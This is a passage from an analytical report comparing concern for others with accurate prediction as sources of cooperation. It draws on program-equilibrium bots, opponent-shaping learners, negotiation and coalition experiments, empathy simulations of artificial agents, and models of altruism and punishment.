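5. So there is a proof of "A and B". Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

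The same argument cannot lead to mutual defection, because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation and defects only when it finds none. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the argument and also covers whether either player would want to switch programs. If Tanya submitted a program that defected against FairBot, FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates, provided the formal system proves only truths. FairBot would then defect, and Tanya would get 1 point.

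Neither program refers to the other player's payoff. The lack of concern is obvious in PrudentBot, another program from the same paper, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBots therefore cooperate with each other and with FairBots, but they exploit a program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues defend this by comparing the unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker, since nobody thinks they owe such a virus a favour. In a footnote they add that if someone cared about viruses nearly as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma.

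They do not claim that intelligent agents in general will cooperate this way. Their setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the search for proofs might take impossibly long. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. Each simulation has some chance of ending the chain, so the programs don't simulate each other forever. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, since both start by cooperating and then copy the other player.

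A fairly accurate prediction may also replace a proof. Suppose Cinque has committed to cooperating if and only if he predicts that Tanya will, and his predictions are right with probability *p* whatever she does. She expects 3*p* points from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting, so she expects more from cooperating when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

Language models can now make related forecasts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. It is harder to predict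 what a strategy will do against a program that is analysing it in turn.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a model write programs to play against each other, letting it read the opponent's previous program before revising its own. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. The results were less favourable in the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points when an opponent takes one of their own colour. When the researchers calculated which agents would spread through a population, those told only to maximise their score displaced both those told to avoid exploiting others and those told to deceive. Yet in both games, agents of every kind generally scored highest against partners told to avoid exploitation, so the self-interested agents did well partly because some of their partners avoided exploiting them.

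Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think that cooperation should be based on mutual advantage when AI agents act for someone else. They argue that an agent with access to a client's bank account should not give the money away out of generosity.

### Influencing how a partner learns

People designed tit for tat and FairBot. Getting self-interested agents to discover such strategies themselves is harder. A *naive learner* repeatedly makes whatever small change to its strategy would raise its own score if the other player's strategy stayed the same. Foerster and colleagues found that two naive learners usually end up defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each treats the other's strategy as fixed, so neither accounts for how its own defections lead the other to learn to defect.

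Their method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), adds a forecast of the partner's next lesson. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner is about to make to raise V₂. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can steer it. If it rewards cooperation and punishes defection, a partner who cares only about V₂ will learn to cooperate. The partner's score does appear in the LOLA learner's calculation, but only to predict what the partner will do, whereas an agent with a positive concern weight would count V₂ as part of its own goal.

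In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners learned to play consistently with tit for tat 81% of the time, against 20.8% for naive pairs. On a scale where constant cooperation scores −1 per round and constant defection −2, LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and naive pairs −1.98. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners collected were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's strategy from its behaviour, not far above the 50% expected from indiscriminate collecting. The original results therefore depended on direct access to the partner's strategy, which people can't have and competing companies would rarely allow.

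LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each learner acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt itself.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They built agents on sequence models, the family that includes language models, and trained each agent to maximise its own reward in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out during play. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

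The researchers then reconstructed how this had happened. Training against varied partners taught an agent to identify its partner's strategy and adapt to it within a game. A new agent trained against it learned to exploit this through *extortion*, pushing it into cooperating while taking the larger share of the points. When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both were cooperating without any goodwill.

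Cooperation collapsed when Weis and colleagues trained agents only against other learners, and also when they told agents at the start who their partner was. Agents with that information no longer needed to learn from their partner's behaviour, so the partner had less opportunity to influence them through it. These results come from small networks playing one game, but *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) provides some evidence that larger systems can influence each other too. It found that language-model agents could steer each other's learning through interaction alone, both to exploit a partner and to promote cooperation. An agent that adapts to its partner without shaping it in return may therefore be exploited.

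### When knowing more makes conflict worse

So far each player has known what the other wanted, but people are often unsure. In *Cognitive Empathy in Conflict Situations*, Gauer and Kuzmics (2020) tested mathematically whether understanding an opponent's motives better would reduce conflict. In their model, players can give up a small part of their payoff to secretly learn the other's exact preferences, which they call acquiring cognitive empathy. Their main result concerns games in which no pair of definite moves would satisfy both players.

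Gauer and Kuzmics give the example of a penalty kick in football. A goalkeeper with a bruised left side may slightly prefer to dive right, and the kicker can choose whether to make the effort to find this out. If both players always learned each other's preferences, each would randomise so that the other did equally well going left or right. Neither would then benefit from the knowledge, so neither would want to make the effort. But if neither ever made the effort, goalkeepers with different preferences would behave differently, and a kicker could gain by finding out which kind she faced. In equilibrium, players therefore learn the other's preferences only some of the time, even when doing so takes almost no effort. They use what they learn to compete, because their interests in a penalty kick are opposed.

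Understanding is more useful when the players could benefit from coordinating. In another of Gauer and Kuzmics's games, some players always prefer one action, some always prefer the other, and some only want to match their partner. If learning the partner's type is easy enough, everyone does so, because a player who wants to match has to know whether her partner has a fixed preference. Similarly, Bill has to learn that Rose prefers blue before he thinks to offer a swap. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* reports negotiation experiments in which perspective-taking helped people find hidden agreements.

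Whether knowledge helps a player also depends on whether the other player knows she has it. Gauer and Kuzmics cite a proof by Abraham Neyman that a player can never lose by having better information in secret, because the other player's behaviour stays the same. If the information is not secret, the better-informed player can end up worse off.

A two-round prisoner's dilemma shows how this can destroy cooperation. Suppose Tanya and Cinque are both selfish, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is committed to tit for tat. Tanya expects Cinque to cooperate in the first round. If she cooperates too, she gets 3 points. She can then defect in the second round and get 5 from a tit-for-tat player or 1 from a selfish one, so she expects a total of 3 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 points. If she defects in the first round, she gets 5 points and then 1, for a total of 6. So she cooperates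 in the first round, and Cinque does the same for the same reason. Their actual scores depend on what they find out before they start.

| What the players know | Tanya's total | Cinque's total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows that the other is selfish | 4 | 4 |
| Tanya secretly learns that Cinque is selfish | 6 | 1 |
| Both know it of each other, and know that they know | 2 | 2 |

Secret insight benefits Tanya but badly harms Cinque. Open and accurate insight into each other's motives leaves both worse off than their mistaken beliefs did. However, two people who would gladly reciprocate, but who wrongly suspect each other of selfishness, would gain from learning the truth. Better prediction therefore promotes cooperation when the motives it reveals are cooperative, or when the players have some leverage over each other that makes motives matter less.

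### What prediction depends on

Each way of cooperating without concern depends on a different feature of the players' situation.

| Source of cooperation | What it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | A future that counts enough, and the ability to see and punish defection | A known last round, impatience, or cheating that nobody notices |
| Readable programs | Each side can inspect how the other decides, and neither can change it afterwards | Hidden or forged code, or code too complex to analyse |
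| Shaping a learner | A partner who adapts to how others treat it | A partner whose behaviour is fixed |

These features are common enough to explain a lot of cooperation between people who feel nothing for each other, including people who want quite different things. They are less common when one party is much more powerful than the other, because the stronger party has little to fear from defecting if the weaker one can't retaliate.

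Some theorists think that self-interested players could cooperate even without any of these features. In an argument that Barasz and colleagues trace to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s, Tanya knows that Cinque reasons exactly as she does, so she concludes that he will choose whatever she chooses. She cooperates because they each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". It requires the players to think alike, but not to value the same things. The usual objection is that Tanya's choice does not cause Cinque's, so she would do better by defecting whatever he has decided. Even if the argument is sound, few real players could be confident that a stranger reasons exactly as they do.

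Suppose Bill and Rose agree to swap caps by post, once, under false names, and each has to send a parcel before the other's arrives. Neither can inspect the other's intentions, punish the other for sending an empty parcel, or teach the other to behave better next time. However well they predict each other, each gains by keeping their own cap. Batson and Ahmad's participants were in a similar position, and almost none of those without induced empathy cooperated. Bill and Rose would both send their caps if each had a concern weight just above 0.25.

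## Experiments that compare caring with predicting

Bill and Rose's swap by post is hard because each is tempted to cheat. They could also miss a good swap because neither has noticed that the other prefers the opposite colour. Caring should do more to help people resist the temptation to cheat, and predicting more to help them notice a good swap. So when an experiment finds that one capacity helps more than the other, we need to know which obstacle the participants faced.

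### Selling a gas station

Adam Galinsky and three colleagues ran the negotiation experiments in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* with business students. In one exercise, a buyer and a seller bargained over a gas station. The buyer's highest possible price was below the lowest the seller could accept, so they couldn't reach a deal on price alone. But the seller needed money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers to run the station. Pairs who discovered this could agree on a lower price plus a promise of work.

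Galinsky and colleagues formed 76 pairs and varied only the buyers' instructions. They told some buyers to focus on their own role, and others to try to understand what the owner was feeling and imagine what they would feel in the owner's place. They told the rest to try to understand what the owner was thinking, including the owner's "interests and purposes" in selling.

| Instruction to the buyer | Pairs that reached a deal | Seller's satisfaction with their treatment (1 to 7) |
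|---|---|---|
| Focus on your own role | 39% | 5.0 |
| Understand what the owner feels | 54% | 6.3 |
| Understand what the owner thinks | 76% | 5.7 |

The experiment gives good evidence that perspective-taking worked better than no special instruction, but only weak evidence that it worked better than empathy. If the instructions made no difference, a gap as large as the one between perspective-taking (76%, or 19 of 25 pairs) and no special instruction (39%, or 9 of 23) would appear in about one experiment in a hundred. The gap between perspective-taking and empathy (54%, or 15 of 28) falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.089). All three groups were small.

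Both instructions set buyers a cognitive task, one about the seller's emotions and the other about the seller's thoughts. Neither asked buyers to feel anything, and Galinsky and colleagues did not report what buyers felt. The perspective-taking instruction also nearly gave away the answer, because a buyer looking for the owner's purposes in selling will probably ask why the station is for sale, and the seller will then mention a boat.

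Sellers whose buyers received the instruction about feelings were significantly more satisfied than sellers in either of the other groups, so the instruction did change how buyers behaved. Galinsky and colleagues suggest that this goodwill could help the same people reach later agreements, and that empathy may be more useful in disputes, where people often arrive angry and want someone to hear them out. They did not test either idea.

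In an earlier round, 35 pairs of students negotiated without special instructions and filled in questionnaires a week later. Pairs who scored higher on perspective-taking were more likely to find the deal, though this result was barely statistically significant. Pairs who scored higher on empathic concern found fewer deals, but that could easily be chance. Because the questionnaires came after the negotiation, finding the deal may have led students to think of themselves as people who see both sides.

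### Trading a bonus for holiday

The second exercise is more relevant to differing values, because the two sides ranked several goods differently. A recruiter and a job candidate negotiated eight issues, with set point values for each side. They wanted opposite things equally strongly on two issues, including salary, and the same thing on two others, including job location. On each of the remaining four, one side cared more than the other.

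The bonus, for example, was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate but only 1,600 to the recruiter. Holiday was worth up to 4,000 points to the recruiter, who wanted to grant less of it, and 1,600 to the candidate. If points rise evenly between the extremes, splitting both issues down the middle gives each side 2,000 points from one and 800 from the other, or 2,800 in total. If the candidate instead gets her preferred bonus and the recruiter gets his preferred holiday terms, each gets 4,000. They are in the same position as Bill and Rose, with bonus and holiday in place of the caps.

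Galinsky and colleagues ran this exercise with 73 pairs and gave similar instructions to the recruiters.

| Instruction to the recruiter | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Pairs that reached the maximum total of 13,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Imagine how the candidate's situation feels | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Understand what the candidate thinks | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

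The two kinds of instruction did not differ significantly in total points, although only perspective-taking clearly beat the control group. They differed more in who got the extra points. Pairs with a perspective-taking recruiter made 1,189 more points than control pairs, with 705 going to the recruiter and 484 to the candidate. Pairs with an empathizing recruiter made 750 more than control pairs. Their candidates gained 1,173 points and their recruiters lost 423, although that loss could be due to chance.

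Both sides gained from the recruiter's perspective-taking, so it produced more cooperation, while the empathy instruction mostly produced generosity.

This is roughly what concern without good information would look like. If the recruiter gives the candidate her full bonus, he loses 1,600 points and she gains 4,000. A recruiter with a concern weight above 1,600/5,600, or about 0.29, would do this and ask for nothing in return. Giving way on holiday would require a weight above 0.71, and on salary a weight above 0.5. So a recruiter with a weight of 0.4 who knew what the candidate wanted most would concede only the bonus, which is an efficient outcome. Without that knowledge, he might give way on salary out of the same concern, even though he would lose a point for every point she gained.

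The exercise also gave the negotiators no opportunity to cheat. Once both sides had signed, the recruiter couldn't take the holiday terms and withhold the bonus, so even a selfish negotiator would want to make the trade as soon as he discovered it. Perspective-taking did well when the main obstacle was discovering the trade, and we can infer little from that about Bill and Rose at the post office.

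Galinsky and colleagues introduce their experiments with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which has a similar structure. President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its nuclear weapons from the island. This let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claim that he had saved Cuba. An adviser, Tommy Thompson, proposed this because he had lived with Khrushchev and knew how much he needed to save face. The case suggests that adversaries can find such trades without warmth between them, though one anecdote is weak evidence.

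### Choosing an ally

Debra Gilin, one of Galinsky's co-authors, later led a set of studies, published in 2013, in which perspective-taking and empathy were each more useful on a different task. Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder* describes a war game in which players chose in each round whether to disarm or attack. Players who scored high on perspective-taking did well, while those who scored high on empathy did badly.

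The other task was a coalition game. Undergraduates talked in groups of three, and each then secretly picked one of the other two as a partner for a round in which they could earn money. They succeeded only if the person they picked had also picked them. Empathy helped more than perspective-taking in this game. In another experiment with the same game, the researchers told players to focus on empathy instead of perspective-taking. According to Scientific American, this made the players more emotionally responsive and doubled their chances of a match.

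These players had little reason to cheat. Each had to work out who would choose them, which depends largely on who likes whom. Empathic players may have won because they were better at predicting these choices, or because responsive people are pleasant to talk to, so others picked them. In the second case, empathy would have worked through its effect on the other players, without making the empathic player any less selfish. Either way, when two players matched, the third had no partner, so success in this game meant cooperation between only two of the three.

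Later evidence weakens the case for relying on perspective-taking in conflicts and empathy in alliances. In *Taking the Perspective of Your Opponents to Get Favorable Coalition Outcomes* (Cantiani, Erle and Van Beest, 2023), 567 participants played a three-person coalition game with real incentives. People who habitually took others' perspectives were more likely to end up in a coalition, and they earned more. Judging by its title, *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* (2025) found that the habit predicted success but inducing people to take others' perspectives did not. The gas-station instruction may therefore have worked because it told buyers what to look for, which would not help in every task.

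### Paying people for accurate forecasts

Being told to take someone's perspective, or scoring high on a perspective-taking questionnaire, does not guarantee accurate predictions. Artinger and colleagues measured accuracy directly. Each of 116 students divided 90 units of money as the dictator in a dictator game and as the proposer in an ultimatum game, and named the smallest ultimatum offer they would accept. The students then estimated the others' choices, and the researchers paid them based on their accuracy.

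The researchers measured empathy with the empathic concern questionnaire and a test with photographs of emotional faces. For each photograph, students rated how strongly they felt with the person. These ratings are closer to affective empathy than anything the negotiation studies measured. Neither measure was significantly related to how much students offered in either game. Artinger and colleagues limit this conclusion to neutrally described games, in which nobody appears to be in need.

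Students who scored high on the perspective-taking questionnaire were no more accurate in their forecasts either. Galinsky and colleagues used the same scale with their 35 pairs, so their successful buyers may have been more willing to ask about the seller's plans without being any better at guessing them.

The more generous half of the students predicted more accurately than the more selfish half, averaging 1.12 against 1.04 on a scale from 0 to 2. Artinger and colleagues explain this with an argument from the psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski that someone thinking of cooperating needs to know whether the other player will take advantage, while someone who will defect regardless doesn't. But people may also assume that others resemble them. The most common offer in both games was 44% of the money, so generous students who guessed this way would often have been right.

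The selfish students predicted the smallest offer that others would accept as accurately as the generous ones did, and this was the prediction they could profit from. Selfish students who predicted it better had higher expected earnings, while accuracy made no difference to the generous students' earnings. A selfish proposer who knows that the other player will accept 30 units can offer exactly that and keep 60. Both then earn more than they would after a refusal, so prediction helps them agree, but the proposer gets most of the gain.

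### Psychopathy and autism

People high in psychopathic traits seem to offer a natural comparison, since many lack concern for others but may still be good at reading them. If caring is essential to cooperation, they should defect more, but the results vary. *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an early study in which men high in these traits defected no more than other men. A later study found that people with stronger traits cooperated less, but only among men, and studies of male prisoners also found less cooperation. Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019), in *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, summarise the earlier research more confidently, treating psychopathic traits as a predictor of defection.

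Even a consistent result would be hard to interpret, because psychopathy involves much more than a lack of concern. Impulsiveness, one of the traits associated with defection, makes a player give little weight to the next round, which undermines cooperation in repeated play however well the player predicts. Psychopathy could also help cooperation a little. The title of *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* suggests that a readiness to punish may have this effect. A person who doesn't mind hurting a defector makes a more believable threat than one who would feel sorry for them.

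Psychopathy is also hard to measure. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021) had prisoners play a prisoner's dilemma and three other games, then fill in a questionnaire about their own psychopathic traits. Dishonesty is one of those traits, so the most psychopathic prisoners may have given the least reliable answers.

Some psychologists describe autism as the reverse case, in which people have difficulty working out what others think but have ordinary concern for them. There is very little evidence on how this affects cooperation. Artinger and colleagues cite an ultimatum-game study in which autistic children aged 6 to 10 were more likely than other children to accept low offers and to refuse fair ones. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so this is a mixed result for cooperation. The children may have had trouble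 judging what counts as a normal offer. We can't infer from this how much they cared about the other player, and the result may not apply to autistic adults.

### Agents that share a partner's hunger

Researchers can remove one capacity from an artificial agent and leave everything else in place, which they can't do with people. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, based a simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

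The Possessor learns by trial and error, and its reward is the reduction in its "drive", a number that measures how far its energy is from the ideal level. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of it:

- In the first version, the Possessor has no information about the Partner's energy, and its drive depends only on its own.
- In the "cognitive empathy" version, the Possessor can see the Partner's energy, but its drive still depends only on its own.
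- In the "affective empathy" version, the Possessor cannot see the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive is added to its own: D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner).
- The "full empathy" version has both features.

Only the two versions with a shared drive learned to keep both agents from running out of energy. The Possessor that could see the Partner's hunger without sharing it let the Partner run out, just as the first version did. The Possessor that shared the drive but could not see the Partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. The Possessor with both features learned to pass food mainly when the Partner's energy was low.

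The failure of the cognitive version is not very surprising, because the Partner could neither return a favour nor punish a refusal. A Possessor with no stake in the Partner's energy therefore had nothing to gain by feeding it, even if it could clearly see that the Partner was hungry. The simulation resembles a dictator game in this respect. It was also an easy test of generosity, since a Possessor that passed food gave up at most one turn in which it could have eaten.

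Another of their simulations was a better test. Both agents moved around a two-dimensional field, and either could become too weak to move and need the other to bring food. Even a purely selfish agent might have had a reason to keep its partner alive, because it could later need rescuing. Agents that only saw each other's energy still did not learn to help, but this doesn't show that prediction could never have produced helping. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners also failed to discover reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma, although they would have done well if both had reciprocated.

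The shared drive in Yoshida and Man's agents could equally well be called concern instead of affective empathy, because its weights of 1 and 0.5 amount to a concern weight of one third in this report's terms. It also resembles personal distress, because the agent feeds its partner to lower its own drive. Unlike the intern who went out for coffee, the agents could not escape, since the partner's hunger counted in their drive wherever they were and whatever they saw. An agent that could switch off the connection might have learned to do that instead of sharing its food.

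### Changing concern and prediction separately

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026, revised August 2026) separated caring from predicting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Tanya and Cinque's. Its agents use active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which an agent favours actions with a low "expected free energy". This score combines how bad the expected outcome is with how little the agent would learn from it. In this game, the first part is the expected number of points with the sign reversed. Each agent weighs its own outcome against its partner's using a concern weight λ, as Tanya did.

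The forecast of the partner's next move is a separate component. All the agents make a simple forecast from the history of play. Some also have a fuller model that starts with many guesses about how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistently it acts and how much it cares. After each round, the model gives more weight to the guesses that fit the partner's behaviour.

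The researchers could therefore change the forecast without changing the concern, or the reverse. They ran 25 games of 100 rounds for each pair.

| Pair | Share of rounds with mutual cooperation | Share of rounds with mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents with the simple forecast | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Two selfish agents with the fuller model | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Two agents with λ = 0.6 and the fuller model | 0.95 | 0.00 |

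Better prediction alone did not increase cooperation, but adding concern to the same predictive model made agents cooperate almost constantly. After an accidental defection, pairs with high concern weights soon went back to cooperating, while pairs with low weights usually stayed in mutual defection. This fits the earlier finding that empathy helps people keep cooperating despite noise.

But concern made an agent easy to exploit. When an agent with a concern weight of 0.6 met a selfish one, it averaged 4.99 fewer points per round than its partner, and the largest possible gap was 5. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, because its design did not let predictions lower its concern weight.

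Albarracin and colleagues describe their parameter as empathic concern and say that they did not model shared feeling or emotional contagion. They set the parameter's value by hand, so the simulation can show what concern does once an agent has it, but not whether feeling another's distress would produce it.

### Looking one step ahead

The zero for the selfish pairs follows from the rules of the game, because these agents considered only the current round and even a perfect forecast would not have made a selfish one cooperate. The comparison confirms the argument about a single prisoner's dilemma, but it cannot show whether prediction leads to cooperation when players care about later rounds.

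Albarracin and colleagues tested some agents that looked further ahead. In one experiment, an agent with a concern weight of 0.3 played 60 rounds against tit for tat. It cooperated in 47.0% of rounds when it considered one round at a time and in 94.7% when it planned two rounds ahead. Its average score rose from 2.37 to 2.93 points per round. Its concern weight was the same in both cases, so the whole increase came from planning further ahead.

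The 47% probably arises because, at a weight of 0.3, the best reply in a single round is the opposite of the partner's move. The agent therefore alternates between cooperating and defecting against a partner that copies the agent's last move.

Albarracin and colleagues don't report testing whether a completely selfish agent that planned two rounds ahead would also cooperate with tit for tat, but the payoffs strongly suggest an answer. Suppose tit for tat is about to cooperate.

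| Plan for the next two rounds | Points for the selfish agent |
|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Cooperate, then cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Defect, then defect | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The best plan is to cooperate now and defect in the next round. But when the next round comes, the agent makes a new two-round plan that again starts with cooperation, so it never defects. If it had defected by accident and tit for tat was about to retaliate, the best plan would still start with cooperation, because cooperating and then defecting earns 0 + 5 points, while defecting twice earns 1 + 1.

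This assumes that the agent knows how its partner responds, which a selfish agent may never find out. If the agent always defects, a partner playing tit for tat will defect in every round after the first and look much like a partner that always defects. An agent with a weight of 0.3 tries both moves often enough to notice the difference. Some concern, or just curiosity, might therefore help an agent discover that cooperation is in its own interest.

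Planning ahead sometimes reduced cooperation. At a weight of 0.4, planning three rounds ahead lowered mutual cooperation from 52.9% to 46.1% of rounds when the agent's partner had equal concern but did not plan ahead. These partners barely responded to how the agent had just treated them, so cooperating now brought little benefit later. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that planning magnifies whatever the agent expects from its partner. They also accept that in longer relationships, or where reputation matters, patient self-interest might produce some of the cooperation that concern produces in their model.

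### What each capacity contributes

Prediction is most useful for finding out what cooperation would consist of. The perspective-taking recruiters came closest to the best possible deal because they were better at discovering which concessions were worth making. Prediction can also give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate with a partner who reciprocates, but only if the agent looks far enough ahead.

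Concern is most useful when the players know what cooperation would involve but each is tempted to defect, with no prospect of later reward or punishment. A player who feels it ends up worse off when the other side doesn't respond in kind, and it can be wasteful when that player doesn't know what the other side needs.

The simulations give some evidence that caring and predicting work better together. When both of Albarracin and colleagues' agents had a concern weight of 0.4, mutual cooperation rose from 28.5% of rounds with the simple forecast to 53.0% with the fuller model. At a weight of 0.3 it rose from 1.5% to 19.5%, and at 0.5 it was 82.9% with either. So better prediction mainly helped agents whose concern was already almost strong enough for them to cooperate. Part of the increase may have come from curiosity, because agents with the fuller model also got credit for moves that would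 teach them about their partner.

What affective empathy adds to concern is less clear. The simulated agents had concern written into their objectives. Of the studies of people, only Artinger and colleagues asked participants how strongly they shared a feeling, and the answers were unrelated to generosity. The most promising evidence is the sellers' satisfaction and the matches in the coalition game, which suggest that people respond well to someone who pays attention to their feelings. This could make them more willing to cooperate later, but nobody tested that by having the gas-station pairs negotiate again.

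## When only one side cares

Suppose Tanya has a concern weight of 0.5 and Cinque has a weight of 0. She cooperates whatever he does, so he defects and gets 5 points in every round while she gets 0. Albarracin and colleagues' caring agent fell behind its selfish partner by almost exactly this much. Cinque could exploit Tanya even if she cared much less, because cooperating is her best reply to a partner who always defects at any weight above 0.2.

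Tanya isn't making a mistake by her own values, since she values Cinque's 5 points at 2.5 and mutual defection at only 1. But she would value mutual cooperation at 3, and her generosity removes Cinque's only reason to cooperate. Two selfish but sufficiently patient players could have got 3 points each by threatening each other with defection.

An agent loses less from being exploited when its partner has different priorities. If Rose sends Bill her red cap and he sends nothing back, she loses only a third as much as he gains. She can bear a few such losses while she looks for a better partner.

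### Why threats weaken

A little concern on both sides makes repeated cooperation easier. Suppose Tanya and Cinque both have a weight of λ, and each threatens to defect forever if the other defects. Defecting against a cooperator is now worth 5(1 − λ), while mutual defection is still worth 1. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

δ ≥ (2 − 5λ)/(4 − 5λ).

This holds for weights up to 0.2. Above that, the threat is no longer credible. Both players are supposed to defect forever after a defection, but if Tanya expects Cinque to defect, she would rather cooperate. If Cinque is selfish, the only equilibrium of a single round is for her to cooperate while he defects, so he would get 5 points a round instead of 3 by giving up on mutual cooperation.

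Two players with weights between 0.2 and 0.4 can still threaten to fall back on the equilibrium in which both randomise. Cooperation then requires δ ≥ 1/(4 − 5λ), so the minimum δ rises with concern.

| Concern weight of both players | How much the next round must count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Just below 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.4 | 0 |

A different threat can work better. Suppose a player who defects must then cooperate for one round while the other defects, after which both cooperate again. If Tanya has a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, she is willing to impose this penalty, because her best reply to a cooperator is still to defect. A selfish Cinque will accept the penalty if the next round counts at least two-thirds as much as the present one. But if he keeps defecting instead, she would rather give in, and he may guess this. If her weight is above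 0.4, she would not want to impose the penalty at all.

Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists are easy to exploit, and that this can lead family members to behave in ways that leave all of them worse off. They also argued that altruists struggle to enforce agreements because they are so reluctant to punish betrayal, and that others may see an altruist as a "softy" and ignore his threats.

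Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, worked out when this drawback outweighs the reduced temptation to cheat. His players choose how large a favour to do each other, and his measure of altruism works like λ. Players with some concern keep doing small favours after cooperation breaks down, so the prospect of a breakdown deters cheating less. If the giver's loss grows with the square of the favour's size, players with a weight of 0.1 keep giving only 11% of the ideal amount after a breakdown, and their concern still makes cooperation easier overall. If the loss grows with the fourth power, the giver loses almost nothing on small favours, and the same players keep giving 48%. To sustain the ideal amount, they must then value the next round at least 0.36 times as much as the present one, compared with 0.25 for selfish players, so their concern makes cooperation harder.

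Nakao cites research on group lending, in which borrowers share responsibility for repayment, as evidence from outside the model that close ties make people reluctant to punish each other. In Thailand, groups with close social ties were more likely to default. The historian Timothy Guinnane gave a similar reluctance as a reason for the failure of German-style credit cooperatives in nineteenth-century Ireland. But close neighbours also tend to suffer the same bad harvests, so their defaults may have had little to do with reluctance to punish.

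Concern for others can also weaken a punishment. *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) points out that a fine is a milder penalty for someone who cares about the people who receive it. In Povey's model, islanders finish their beers one at a time, and each can either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. The others can threaten to throw their own bottles at anyone who litters. Povey found that the island stays clean only within a range of altruism. Islanders below that range are too tempted to litter, while those above it still sometimes prefer littering to a long walk, and the threat of retaliation no longer stops them.

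There is some experimental evidence that altruists punish less. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) cites a public goods experiment with American students in which a one-standard-deviation increase in altruism reduced spending on punishment by 0.13 standard deviations. This supports the objection, but the effect is small.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a similar problem with charity in a 1975 essay, which *The Independent Review* reprinted in 2025 as *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. A Samaritan decides whether to help a recipient, and the recipient decides whether to work. In Buchanan's "active" version, the Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does. In the "passive" version, she prefers to help only if the recipient doesn't work. In either case, the recipient can get help by not working. The active Samaritan resembles Tanya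 with a weight above 0.4, and the passive Samaritan resembles Tanya with a weight between 0.2 and 0.4.

According to the economics website ProMarket, Buchanan's remedy involved "strategic courage". The Samaritan has to refuse help that she would like to give, so that the recipient has a reason to change. Suppose Cinque always defects against Tanya, but would cooperate from then on if she defected once. By her own valuation, punishing him leaves her 5λ − 1 worse off in that round, but each later round of mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 5λ more to her than being exploited.

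| Tanya's concern weight | Cost of punishing once | Gain in each later round | Later rounds needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
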